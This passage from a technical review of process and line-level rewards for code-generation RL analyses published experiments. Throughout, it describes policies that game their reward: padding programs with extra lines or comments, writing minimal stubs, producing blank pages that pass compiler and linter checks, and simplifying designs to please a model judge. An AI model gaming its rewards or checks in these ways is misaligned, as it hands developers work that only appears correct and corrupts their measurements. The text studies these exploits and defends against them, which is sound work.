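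On those problems, Delta has an advantage untested in the mathematics runs. Under Clip, a short stub avoids every penalty and gets the highest possible total, and it also scores well when the minimum is used. Under Delta, the return from the first line equals that line's rating regardless of program length, and the last line earns nothing from the scorer, so stopping early brings no gain.

Delta also suits code that corrects itself, for example by redefining a function. The minimum rule penalizes every line before the faulty first version, even if the final program passes. Delta penalizes only the lines that received the low ratings. This matters less in mathematical solutions, where one wrong step usually spoils the steps after it.

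Delta alone would still reward filler that the scorer overrates, which is a reason to apply Clip first. The threshold η must then be set carefully. If the scorer gives comments a neutral 0 and η is 0.5, every comment loses half a point. Unless the developer exempts comment lines, the policy will probably stop writing them, including those that plan the code.

The single-step exploit applies directly to line scorers, because the policy also controls where lines break. JavaScript and C allow a whole program on one line, and Python allows several statements on a line with semicolons. Running an automatic formatter before scoring would restore the line breaks. Standard code-analysis tools can also find unreachable lines and many unused definitions, which gives developers a better defence than the text-matching detector that failed in PURE's run. These tools will miss pointless code that runs,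 such as a loop that checks a correct result again.

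## Training runs with a learned line-level scorer in code

The padding that spoiled the mathematics runs also appears in code. When Dai and colleagues at ByteDance and Oregon State University rewarded a policy for line scores, it padded its programs with extra lines. After they closed that loophole, it padded them with extra comments.

The experiments used two small models, ByteDance's in-house Doubao-Lite and the open Qwen2.5-7B. Each was fine-tuned on example answers, then trained with PPO on a mix of prompts that included the roughly 30,000 coding problems. An ordinary model of human preferences scored the responses to non-coding prompts.

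To collect data for the scorer, Dai and colleagues first ran PPO with test results as the only reward. The Qwen run lasted about 300 updates, and they saved the policy after updates 50, 100, 150 and 200. Each saved policy wrote five programs per coding problem. After labelling, the researchers kept 165,000 programs, averaging 16 lines each. The scorer started from the weights of the first run's value model, and the next PPO run used the scorer's rating as a reward at each line break.

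Line breaks were hard to find because Qwen's vocabulary often merges a newline with the characters before it, such as a colon or a closing bracket. Dai and colleagues picked the 50 most frequent tokens that contain a newline and gave line rewards only at those tokens. A policy could escape a low rating by ending a bad line with a rarer newline token, though nothing in the paper suggests this happened.

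### Two exploits and two patches

At first, the reward for each line was the scorer's rating. The policy learned to write many lines that the scorer rated above zero, because each one added to the total. Dai and colleagues then divided each line's reward by the number of lines in the program, which is the mean rule from the theory section.

The policy next filled its programs with comments. The researchers attribute this to correct comments being much easier to write than correct code. They therefore added a third label, 0, for every comment line, so that the scorer would learn to rate comments as neutral.

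Both exploits appeared even though the training objective included a KL penalty. Neither was the two-line stub, which fits the prediction in the theory section that a policy would find padding first.

The paper reports no measurements of either exploit. It doesn't give the number of extra lines or comments, or the pass rate of the policies that wrote them, and it has no run with only one of the two patches. An appendix plots how well the policies solved problems during training, but not the average line score, so readers can't check whether the two diverged. The account is good evidence that a policy will learn to pad its code, but weak evidence about how much damage padding does or how completely the patches stop it.

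The second patch covers only comment lines, so the other kinds of padding from the theory section can still get +1. A line of code that ends with a comment presumably keeps its ordinary label. Averaging can also be exploited. *ScalePRM* (2025) observed in mathematics that when the reward was the share of correct steps, policies put the whole solution into a single step.

### What the weights allow

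With Dai and colleagues' weights of 0.25 for failing programs and 0.025 for passing ones, averaging the line scores keeps every failing program's reward at or below 0.25 and every passing program's at or above 0.975. Without averaging, a failing program can easily outscore a passing one. A failing program with six more +1 lines than −1 lines would earn 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, more than the 1.25 for a passing ten-line program with every line scored +1.

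Ordinary failing programs would meet that threshold without any padding. Dai and colleagues' best scorer for Doubao-Lite learned from programs that had all initially failed their tests. They averaged 16.7 lines, of which 67.4% were labeled +1 and 13.2% were labeled −1, a surplus of about nine positive lines per program. If the scorer reproduced those labels and the rewards were simply summed, the average failing program would receive about 2.3, compared with at most 1.4 for a correct program of the same length.

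The smaller weight for passing programs makes the problem worse because, in a plain sum, it cuts a program's line reward by nine-tenths as soon as the program passes. If both weights were 0.25, the correct program would earn 5.2 and stay well ahead. The split weights are safe only with averaging, and the paper doesn't compare them with any other values.

Averaging also leaves very little to gain from adding comments, which makes the second exploit more surprising. Suppose a failing program has 16 lines with an average score of 0.5, and the policy adds 16 comments rated +1. The average rises to 0.75 and the reward from 0.125 to about 0.19. Passing the tests would have raised the original program's reward by at least 0.85. The policy apparently learned to add comments anyway, as it might on problems where it could not pass the tests.

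The KL penalty may have helped the patches more than the paper suggests. Its weight in the Qwen runs was 0.01, so making a single token ten times as probable lowers the reward by 0.023. When line rewards are summed, one more +1 line in a failing program adds 0.25. When they are averaged over 16 lines, it adds only 0.016. The penalty is therefore negligible next to summed line rewards but comparable to averaged ones. No run separates the effect of the penalty from that of the patches.

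### How good the ratings were

The paper prints one program with its labels and the scorer's ratings. The task is to find the shortest password that does not occur inside any password on a list. The program reads the list, defines a helper function that searches one string for another, and then tries to generate a password in a second, incorrect function.

| Line or lines | Label | Scorer's rating |
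|---|---|---|
| Reading the input | +1 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| The helper function | +1 | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Header of the second function | −1 | 0.87 |
| Setting the password to "a" | −1 | 0.93 |
| Checking the password against the list | −1 | −0.69 |

The scorer's output differs from the labels on two lines, and the scorer is probably right on both. A function header without arguments cannot make a program wrong, and neither can a starting value that the next line can change. The labels are −1 because all 20 attempts to continue from the header failed, the kind of error predicted for hard problems in the first section. A model trained on many programs can average out some of these errors, since most function headers in its data are harmless.

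In the example, reading the input and defining a helper function also received nearly the maximum score, although both are easy to write without solving the problem. A policy could raise a failing program's average score by adding more such code, and the neutral label for comments would not prevent this.

The choice of training programs mattered more than their number. Dai and colleagues compared four selections of the Doubao-Lite data, from all 838,000 labelled programs down to the 352,000 that failed at first but had a completable prefix. The policy solved 29.8% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of 612 programming tasks, with the smallest selection. It solved 26.9% with all the data, less than the 28.2% it reached when rewarded for test results alone.

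| Programs used to train the scorer | LiveCodeBench | ByteDance's internal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| All | 26.9% | 34.6% |
| All except those from problems that no attempt could solve | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| Only those from problems with mixed results | 26.9% | 32.5% |
| Only failures with a completable prefix | 29.8% | 35.8% |

Three of the four scorers lowered the LiveCodeBench result, but all four raised the result on the internal benchmark of 245 problems in Chinese. The researchers chose the best selection by its results on the same benchmarks they use for their main claim, so 29.8% and 35.8% are probably slightly inflated.

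They attribute the failure of the full data to problems for which every program passes or every program fails. There, the scorer can predict the label by recognising the problem, without learning anything about individual lines. Such a scorer gives good and bad attempts at the same problem similar ratings. Problems that no attempt solved supplied about 63% of the −1 labels (calculated by subtraction from the paper's totals) and none of the +1 labels.

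The best selection contains no programs from problems on which all the original attempts and their continuations failed. The scorer therefore has the most influence on problems that are missing from its training data, where Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that a learned reward is least reliable.

The pass rate of the resulting policy rose as Dai and colleagues increased the average number of programs per problem in the scorer's data. This agrees with the finding from the gold-reward experiments that fresh data makes a learned reward more robust.

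### Pass rates with and without line rewards

The researchers trained each policy in four ways: with line rewards, with a value model initialized from the scorer, with both, and with neither. All figures are percentages of programs that passed every test.

| Use of the scorer | Doubao-Lite, LiveCodeBench | Doubao-Lite, internal benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
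| Line rewards | 28.9 | 32.3 | 28.5 |
| Starting the value model | 28.2 | 31.4 | 29.6 |
| Both | 29.8 | 35.8 | 30.1 |

Using the scorer both ways gave the best result in every column. On LiveCodeBench, however, Doubao-Lite's gain of 1.6 points amounts to about ten of the 612 problems, and the gain of 0.7 from line rewards alone amounts to about four. Dai and colleagues average their scores over ten runs. These are probably ten rounds of sampling from one trained policy, since each model also wrote ten programs per problem. If so, they give little information about how much results vary between training runs.

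For Qwen, starting the value model from the scorer produced 2.1 of the 2.6 points gained, while the line rewards on their own produced 1.0. The value model does not give the policy any reward, so if this result held in general, developers could get about four-fifths of the benefit without creating a new reward to hack.

Doubao-Lite is a counterexample, because the same use of the scorer had no effect on its LiveCodeBench result and slightly lowered its internal result, although it helped once line rewards were added. Dai and colleagues suggest that a better starting estimate assigns credit more accurately but does nothing about the lack of rewards on unsolved problems. That explanation fits the Doubao-Lite results but not the Qwen results, and two models are too few to tell which is typical.

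Line rewards may have helped Doubao-Lite mainly on medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems, which it could sometimes solve. Training on test results alone raised its pass rate on easy problems from 55.3% to 70.0% but lowered it on medium ones from 9.3% to 7.2%. With the scorer in both roles, the pass rate was 12.0% on medium problems and 69.3% on easy ones. On hard problems, where tests give the least guidance, it was 1.6% with the scorer and 1.7% without it.

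The paper also reports that the scorer helped with programs longer than 100 tokens and made no difference, or did slight harm, with shorter ones. The authors conclude that line-level feedback is most useful in long programs. Padding could also produce part of this pattern. If the comparison groups each policy's programs by their own length, a policy that adds needless lines to easy programs will move them into the longer groups and raise the pass rate there. The average program length under each setting would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't give it.

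These models were weak even by 2024 standards. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model of the time, passed 40.7% of the same LiveCodeBench problems. A more capable policy would fail every attempt on fewer problems, which would reduce the scorer's influence, but it might also find exploits that these policies did not.

### PRLCoder: labels from altered solutions

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained a line scorer on a different kind of label. Their system, PRLCoder, starts from correct reference solutions instead of the policy's own programs. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrites one line of a solution, either to change what the line does or to do the same thing differently. PRLCoder then runs the solution with only that line changed, and labels the new line good if the solution passes its tests and bad otherwise. The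 scorer's input is the program only up to that line. PRLCoder also labels every unaltered prefix of a reference solution as good.

This label is less noisy than one from 20 sampled continuations, but it only measures whether the line works with the original code after it. If the rewritten line renames a variable, that code crashes and the line counts as bad, even though a different continuation would work. The scorer's data also contains no lines that follow a mistake, because the code before the altered line is always correct. During policy training, a mistake at line 3 will lead to many lines of a kind missing from that data.

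These labels fail to penalise padding, as do labels from continuations. A needless assignment does not change the program's behaviour, so the altered solution passes its tests and the line is labelled good.

Ye and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, on APPS+, a collection of about 7,400 programming problems. They held back a quarter of the problems for the final test. The scorer had about 2 billion parameters. They tried both PPO with line scores and DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of good and bad code and needs no scorer.

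| Training method | APPS+ problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 30.0% |
| PPO, learned score for the whole program | 30.8% |
| RLTF, rewards from test results and error locations | 32.4% |
| StepCoder, the best earlier method | 36.1% |
| PPO with the line scorer | 35.2% |
| DPO on pairs of lines | 36.7% |
| DPO on pairs of blocks | 38.8% |

Ye and colleagues' main claim is a gain of 2.7 points over the best method with outcome rewards. The gain comes from DPO on blocks of code, so it is evidence for step-level labels but does not show whether a policy can exploit a line scorer. PPO with the line scorer finished 0.9 points below StepCoder, or about 17 problems in a test set of roughly 1,850. This comparison is loose because Ye and colleagues copied StepCoder's result from its original paper.

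A fairer comparison is between the two learned scores, one for whole programs and one for lines, which both used altered reference solutions. The line scores led by 4.4 points. On LiveCodeBench, the line scorer's policy solved 22.6% of problems, compared with 19.6% for the whole-program scorer's policy and 20.3% for the original model. On HumanEval, an older set of 164 problems, the line scorer's policy was only 0.4 points better than the original model.

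In PRLCoder's published formula, the policy's reward in the PPO runs consists of the line scores and a per-token KL penalty, with no test result. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* nevertheless groups PRLCoder with methods that keep the final tests as an anchor. The tests influenced training only through the scorer's labels. The formula also sums the line scores without dividing by the number of lines. Dai and colleagues' policy padded its programs under the same rule.

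This run is therefore a partial counterexample to the failures in *Reward Under Attack*, where policies trained only on step scores solved almost nothing. Here the pass rate rose by 5.2 points over supervised learning. The policy in *Reward Under Attack* could hardly solve any of its problems to begin with, whereas DeepSeek-Coder already solved about three in ten, so it was capable of writing better programs. The KL penalty may also have kept it close to ordinary code. Or training may have ended before the policy found an exploit, since PURE's policy took about 270 updates to find one.

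PRLCoder's one precaution that bears on hacking is an instruction at the end of every prompt, "Do not add comments when generating", which Ye and colleagues added to keep comments from interfering with the line rewards. They do not report what interference they had seen, or how often the policy followed the instruction. Breaking it carries no penalty, so the policy can learn to ignore it if comments raise its reward. The instruction also does not address needless code.

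Ye and colleagues do not measure reward hacking. They report no program lengths and do not compare the line scores with the pass rate during training. They cite smoothly falling loss curves as evidence of stable training, but a policy that is exploiting its scorer can produce such curves too.

They attribute PPO's weaker result partly to the scorer, which judged only about 75% of lines correctly. They think unimportant lines interfered with its training and long prefixes made it hard to learn which line deserved the reward. Over-optimisation of a poor scorer would also explain a result below StepCoder's, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether the policy exploited the scorer's errors or was only held back by them.

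A preprint from February 2025 reports both kinds of error for an earlier scorer. In that version, Ye and colleagues trained a much smaller policy, with 770 million parameters, on simpler problems. The scorer recognised 84% of the good lines but only 65% of the bad ones, so about one bad line in three got a favourable rating. Reinforcement learning will tend to make such errors more common because it rewards the misrated bad lines, whereas good lines that are rated bad become rarer.

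Line scores also had mixed results in the preprint. With one attempt per problem, the policy trained on line scores solved 18.7% of problems, up from 18.0% before reinforcement learning, but a policy trained on a learned score for the whole program solved 20.1%. With 80 attempts, however, the line-score policy solved 63.8%, compared with 57.9% for the whole-program policy and 60.3% before training. Training on the whole-program score seems to have made the policy more reliable on problems it could already solve but made its attempts less varied, while training on line scores preserved that variety.

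## Training runs with other dense signals in code

PRLCoder's scorer rated about a quarter of lines incorrectly. A compiler is far more accurate about whether a line is valid code, so developers can avoid many rating errors by taking line-level feedback from programming tools. They can also keep a learned score but count it only for programs that pass, or use it only to divide a fixed amount of credit among the lines.

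### Penalties from compilers, linters and model judges

In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models at Amazon to write small web apps in React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces. Each program received an overall score, and individual lines received penalties from three sources. The compiler took off 1 point for every line with an error. The linter ESLint, which checks source code for likely mistakes without running it, took off 0.5 for a fatal error, 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.02 for a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the program from 0 to 10 and named up to three harmful lines, which lost 0.1 to 0.3 points each.

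Each penalty also spread to nearby lines, even correct ones. The lines directly above and below an error received 75% of the penalty, the next ones 50%, and the ones after that 25%.

Padding can raise a program's score under this scheme even though no line can earn a positive score, because the method averages the rewards within each program and harmless lines dilute a penalty. Suppose a 20-line program has one compiler error in the middle, and its lines lose 4 points in total, including the penalty that spreads to nearby lines. The average loss is 0.2 per line. Adding 20 harmless lines well away from the error would cut it to 0.1. Padding cannot raise the score above that of a program with no errors, so the possible gain is much smaller than under a plain sum.

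The line penalties made training faster. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy, more than 80% of the pages written for unseen prompts compiled by step 40. Ordinary GRPO, which used the same overall scores without the line penalties, didn't approach that rate until about step 90. A model judge also preferred the pages from the new method in 62% to 90% of comparisons with GRPO, depending on the stage of training. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and the model that supplied the reward are different models from the same developer, so they may share some preferences.

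Yang and colleagues then removed the model judge and rewarded the policy using only the compiler and linter. About 74% of the programs compiled, but the pages rendered blank. When asked for a crop rotation planner, for example, the policy wrote a heading, two labelled input boxes with broken formatting, and a button filled with meaningless repeated words. The bundler, which prepares the code for the browser, accepted the page, but the browser displayed nothing.

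This is reward hacking without a learned scorer. The tools applied their rules correctly, but the rules cover the form of the code and not what it does. Replacing a line scorer with a compiler removes the scorer's mistaken ratings but leaves the gap between what the reward measures and what the developer wants. The exploit resembles the two-line stub from the theory section, since a nearly empty page gives the tools little to penalise.

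The paper shows one blank page but doesn't report what share of the compiled pages were blank. The setting was also unusually easy to exploit because the reward included no functional tests. On an ordinary programming problem, a program that compiles but does nothing fails the unit tests. Tool penalties are most dangerous on problems that the policy never solves, because an empty program and a serious attempt get the same test result.

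Restoring the model judge brought quality back, and the policies trained with it also had higher compile rates than the run without it, which reached 74%. The judge's prompt set a score of −3 for any program written in plain HTML, to prevent another exploit in which the policy avoids the difficulties of React.

### When the judge becomes the weak point

Adding more feedback from judges did not always help. In one experiment, a vision model received a screenshot of the page and its source code, scored the page, and flagged up to three lines to penalize. With these line penalties at full weight, the compile rate ended 23.6 percentage points below its peak. Cutting their weight to a fifth reduced the drop to 10.8 points. The drop was 2.0 points when the judge had to score the screenshot before receiving the code, and 5.0 points when it gave no line penalties. Each setting had a single run, so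 the difference between 2.0 and 5.0 may be chance, but the 23.6-point drop is harder to explain that way.

Yang and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where Claude Sonnet 4 marked each step of a solution as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Training worked when every step after the first incorrect one received a score of 0. When the judge scored each step independently, the policy's accuracy stayed near its starting level. Giving 0 to every step after the first error may suit code less well, because a line that repairs an earlier mistake gets no credit.

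A policy can still exploit a stronger judge. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write browser games and other interactive pages. An automatic agent clicked and typed its way through each page, and GPT-5.6 Terra then judged the page. On a benchmark of small games, training with this judge's reward raised the functionality score from 56.1 to 60.5 but lowered the appearance score from 81.5 to 71.3. The policy had simplified its designs, and the judge did not penalize this as long as the controls worked.

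A penalty for pages that looked clearly worse than a screenshot of a reference page reduced this exploit. The appearance score recovered to 82.3, but the functionality score fell back to 58.2. When the reference pages came from the untrained policy instead of GPT-5.5, several scores improved at first but deteriorated later in training. A model judge can therefore penalise an exploit that a compiler misses, but the judge is itself a learned reward that a policy can overoptimise. Line-level penalties from a judge would be open to the same overoptimisation on every line.

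### Why PURE declined

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with PURE, which gives a solution a return close to its lowest step score. With PURE, the compile rate rose to about 84%, then fell towards 61% after training step 70. They attribute the decline to "unbounded process-reward aggregation", meaning the sum of the step rewards could grow without limit.

That explanation does not fit PURE's design. PURE's weights on the step scores add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average that stays between the lowest and highest scores, however many steps there are. For example, if every line scores either −1 or 0, PURE's total stays between −1 and 0, while a plain sum can fall further as lines are added.

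The rewards don't explain the decline any better. Several penalties can fall on the same line, so a single token might score well below −1. But the researchers gave every method in the comparison the same overall and token-level rewards, and the others did not decline in this way.

A more plausible cause is that the minimum discards most of the information in the penalties. A page with one compiler error and a page with ten can have the same lowest score, so removing nine errors may barely raise the reward. PURE also gives little or no return to the lines after the worst one. Adapting PURE may also have contributed, since it was designed for a learned scorer of reasoning steps but here received penalties from tools and a judge. No experiment in the paper separates these possibilities.

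The result could also be due to chance. Except where noted, each setting had one random seed, and Yang and colleagues describe their speed-ups as upper bounds. The policies had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the test set had 203 prompts. Several of PURE's runs in mathematics also collapsed, so instability in React is not surprising, but this comparison is weak evidence about the minimum rule in general.

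### Counting the score only when the program passes

Developers can keep a learned score but gate it, counting it only for programs that pass their tests. *ReCode* did this with a scorer for the reasoning that a model writes before its code. The scorer gives the whole passage one number between 0 and 1 rather than scoring each line, but the same gate would work for line scores.

To train the scorer, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model write a line of reasoning for each problem, then produce an improved version and a damaged one. The damage could be a false statement, a missing step or an irrelevant detour. The scorer, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

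Let U be 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, let F be 1 if the answer has the required format, and let s be the reasoning score. The reward is

F + U + U · s.

Without the gate, it would be F + U + s. The table compares the two rules for some invented answers, all in the right format.

| Program | Reasoning score | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
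| Fails | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Passes | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Passes | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Even without the gate, a failing program never outranks a passing one, but the policy can more easily raise its reward by improving its reasoning score than by passing more often. Suppose it passes 10% of the time and its reasoning usually scores 0.1. Without the gate, learning to write reasoning that scores 1.0 adds 0.9 to the average reward, while doubling the pass rate to 20% adds only 0.1. With the gate, the better reasoning score adds 0.09 and the higher pass rate adds 0.11. The policy can still game the scorer, but on hard problems the gate makes the gain in reward much smaller.

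The policy in *ReCode* behaved as this calculation predicts. When *ReCode* added the reasoning score without a gate, the score climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. With the gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate, and performance kept improving. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did better than plain addition but worse than the strict gate over the first 500 steps. None of these runs had a KL penalty, so nothing else in the reward held the policy near its starting point.

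The gated run also produced the best final model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 1,600 steps and averaged its results over nine benchmark scores.

| Training | Average | LiveCodeBench, easy | LiveCodeBench, medium | LiveCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Test results and format only | 54.9% | 58.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| With the gated reasoning score | 58.5% | 68.3% | 20.8% | 9.7% |

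The percentages imply that this part of LiveCodeBench has 41 easy, 53 medium and 72 hard problems. The model trained with the gated score therefore solved four more easy problems and three more medium ones than the model trained on test results, but no more hard ones.

### What a weak scorer can contribute

The scorer produced these gains even though it did only slightly better than chance on a difficult test. The researchers built 219 hand-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, and the scorer scored the sound one higher in 62.6% of them. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was 63.7%. With so few pairs, the scorer's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 69%.

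Good reasoning was also a poor guide to correct code. In a preliminary study, a model judged the reasoning behind about 33,000 programs. Of the programs with flawless reasoning, 27% passed their tests, compared with 23% of those with flawed reasoning. The difference is statistically clear but small. Even a perfect reasoning score would therefore be a weak proxy for correctness, which is a good reason not to reward good reasoning when the program fails.

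With a gate, the learned score alone ranks the programs in a group when they all pass, rather than when they all fail. Plain GRPO gets no training signal from a group that all passes, so the gated score provides one. The scorer's mistakes can do some harm there, because a correct program with a low score receives a negative advantage and becomes less likely, but the programs that training favours in its place are also correct.

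Dai and colleagues instead gave their line scores ten times as much weight in failing programs as in passing ones, to provide guidance where the tests offered none. With gating, failing programs get no dense signal and so lose that guidance.

The loss may be smaller in practice than in theory. Dai and colleagues weighted their scorer towards failures and also saw no measurable benefit on hard LiveCodeBench problems. The two papers used different models and scored different things, but neither shows that a learned dense reward helps with the hardest problems.

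Developers can restore some feedback on failures by grading them with tools. *ReCode* tested a reward of −0.3 for a wrong answer, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that doesn't compile. After 400 steps, the model trained with this reward solved 24.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems, the one trained with the gated reasoning score solved 25.3%, and the one trained with both solved 27.1%. The differences are two to five problems out of 166. The model trained with both rewards solved five hard problems, fewer than the six and seven solved by the models trained with one.

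Gating summed line scores would not stop a policy from padding correct programs, because every highly rated comment in a passing program would still add to the reward. The reasoning score avoided this because it was a single number with a maximum of 1, and the policy trained with it wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than the one trained on test results alone. A line scorer would need both a gate and a limit on the total, such as the mean rule. The gate also fails when the tests are weak, because a program that passes by exploiting them still receives the learned score.

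### Dividing a fixed total among the lines

Another approach removes the gain from padding in both passing and failing programs. The developer first determines the total credit S for the whole program, then uses line-level information only to divide it among the tokens. Token t receives S · aₜ, where aₜ is its share. Because the shares add up to 1, extra lines can take credit from other lines but cannot increase the total. Potential-based shaping has a similar property.

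*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) describes a method that starts from GRPO's advantage for the whole program, which test results determine. If the program runs but fails a test, the training software also runs a known correct solution on the same input and records the values of the variables in both programs. A second language model, acting as a debugger, compares the two records and finds where they first diverge. The tokens there receive the program's entire advantage, and all other tokens receive none.

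In the paper's example, a function should find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence in a list. For the input 1, 3, 3, 5, a faulty program returns 4 instead of 3 because it compares numbers with "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". The faulty and correct programs first diverge when they compare the two 3s, so the method assigns the penalty to that comparison. If the faulty program has 200 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, ordinary sharing divides the advantage equally and gives each token −0.0025. If the faulty stretch has 10 tokens, the method gives each of them −0.05 and the other 190 nothing.

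Comments do not affect the values of variables, so a flattering comment cannot change the recorded values. The debugger might still misread those values, but its errors only move the blame from one part of the program to another and cannot earn a failing program a high reward.

Starting from DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters, the method gave the following results.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
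|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| GRPO, credit shared equally | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| All credit to a random executed part | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| All credit to the last divergence | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| All credit to the first divergence | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Model critique as a dense reward | 76.3% | 66.1% |

The gain over GRPO on HumanEval is about five of 164 problems, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. The full method also added hints about the algorithm to the prompts, and the GRPO baseline did not, so the comparison with random placement is more informative than the one with GRPO. Choosing the first divergence beat random placement by 2.5 points on HumanEval and 1.8 on MBPP.

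The last row is the closest to a direct comparison between adding reward and dividing it. The policy ended below its starting point on HumanEval when a teacher model's critique served as a dense reward, but it improved when a model only located the error. Kumar and colleagues don't say whether the policy was exploiting the critique, so the result is consistent with reward hacking but doesn't establish it.

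The debugger has to be competent. With a 1.5-billion-parameter debugger, the policy scored 78.9% on HumanEval and 66.1% on MBPP, slightly below plain GRPO on both. The policy had already scored 78.6% on HumanEval before training, so its lead over the debugger's own 70.7%, which the paper stresses, is weak evidence that it was not simply copying the debugger's knowledge.

The method also needs a correct solution for every training problem, from which it derives rules about how a program may be structured. A program that breaks these rules receives no reward even if it passes the tests, so a policy could learn to avoid valid algorithms that differ from the reference solution. Kumar and colleagues report that such cases seemed rare, and suggest exempting programs that pass every test.

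### When the total is itself a learned score

BoostAPR is a system for repairing bugs in existing software. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, trained one model to score a whole patch and another, the allocator, to score each group of adjacent edited lines. The allocator's scores determine how a fixed total reward is divided.

Suppose a patch has three edits with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. With BoostAPR's settings, these edits receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the total reward. If the policy adds a pointless fourth edit that also scores 0, the shares become 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The padding reduces the useful edits' shares, and the total changes only if the first model rates the longer patch differently.

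That model is the weak point because its prediction replaces the test result during reinforcement learning, although its training targets came from running patches on tests. The total is therefore a learned score, which a policy could raise without fixing more bugs. Padding would still gain little, because the training targets included a capped penalty for large edits, but other exploits remain possible.

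The scorer takes only the patch as input, not the bug report, so a tidy patch would receive the same score for an unrelated bug. Li and colleagues chose this design because policies trained with scorers whose input also included the report fixed fewer bugs (38.9% or 39.4%, compared with 40.7%). They suspect that those scorers learned to recognise easy bugs instead of good patches. Dai and colleagues had a similar problem with line scorers that could predict a label from the problem alone.

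Despite this weakness, training improved the policy. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects, supervised training brought the 32-billion-parameter policy to 23.4%. Most of the gain after that came from reinforcement learning on the whole-patch score, which raised the result to 38.3%, and the allocator added another 2.4 points. On Defects4J, a set of 835 Java bugs, the allocator added 5.6 points, raising the result from 19.2% to 24.8%.

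The allocator has better evidence than most methods in this field. Its gain on SWE-bench Verified comes from three training runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.6 points. In one of the runs, the allocator led to 30 additional fixes and 18 new failures. Sharing the total credit equally among all tokens gave 37.6%, so the improvement depends on how the credit is divided among them.

The allocator learned from noisy labels. In a patch that passed its tests, every edit counted as good, including any that did nothing. In a patch that failed, the software tried to attribute the failure to the edits in the error trace. This worked directly for 62% of the 9,248 labelled edits. Another 27% needed a cruder rule based on whole functions, and 11% received a uniform label. People who checked 50 labels of each kind agreed with 82% of the direct ones and 64% of the cruder ones. The allocator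 added 3.6 points on bugs similar to those with good traces and 1.1 points on the others.

These errors change only how credit is divided, so they matter less than a line scorer's errors would if its scores were added up. For reward hacking, the errors that matter are those in the whole-patch score. The model that produces this score ranked 82.4% of held-out pairs correctly, but the paper does not plot the score against the share of bugs fixed during training. The fix rate levelled off after about 250 of the 300 updates, and a longer run might have shown whether it would later fall.

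### What a fixed total does not prevent

A fixed total can still reward length indirectly. Padding a failing program doesn't change its total negative advantage, but if that total is spread equally over the tokens, each token is penalized less. An advantage of −0.5 is −0.005 per token over 100 tokens and −0.00125 over 400. Kumar and colleagues avoid this for programs with a located error, about 35% of their samples, by assigning the full penalty to the error regardless of the program's length.

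Discounting can also make a patch's return depend on where its rewards occur. BoostAPR discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per token, so a reward 100 tokens away counts for only 37% of its full value. The return from the first token can therefore be higher if the patch's highly rated edits come first, even when the undiscounted total is the same. Setting the discount factor to 1 would remove this effect.

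Another problem arises when the same shares are used to divide both rewards and penalties among edits. BoostAPR's allocator gives the largest shares to the edits that look most helpful. If a patch scores lower than the value model predicted, those edits can receive much of the penalty, while the edit that caused the failure receives little.

Wang and colleagues handled this in their browser games by dividing the advantage among tokens differently depending on its sign. Their software recorded which functions ran when a click or key press worked. Tokens in those functions received more credit than the rest if the page scored above its group's average, and less blame if it scored below. The average advantage per token always equalled the page's own advantage. Adding this method to the reward with reference screenshots raised the total score for games from 70.3 to 75.3 but left accuracy on ordinary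 web pages almost unchanged at 56.9%.

Dividing a test result also gives no signal when every program in a group gets the same result. Kumar and colleagues reduce this problem by using the share of tests passed, which can differ between failing programs. BoostAPR's learned score can also separate failing patches, but the score may be wrong.

### Token rewards that add to the total

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SRCode, a system that trains models to write code without security flaws. A large teacher model marks the tokens in each program that implement a safeguard, such as a check that an index lies within an array. Each marked token earns 0.2, so the total grows with the number of marked tokens. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, SRCode also spreads a penalty evenly across all the program's tokens. A separate reward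 model contributes the rest of the reward.

The bonus thus adds up across marked tokens, while the penalty has a fixed total. A check with 30 marked tokens earns 6 points, and a redundant copy would earn another 6 if the teacher marked it too. The upper limit on the penalty is also 0.2. If that limit applies to the whole program, which is the natural reading of the formula, two marked tokens outweigh the worst possible vulnerability.

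This kind of padding may do less damage than padding with comments, because the policy has to write something that the teacher accepts as a safeguard, and a second bounds check is usually harmless. But the reward encourages the policy to write long safeguards instead of short ones, and to guard against problems that cannot occur.

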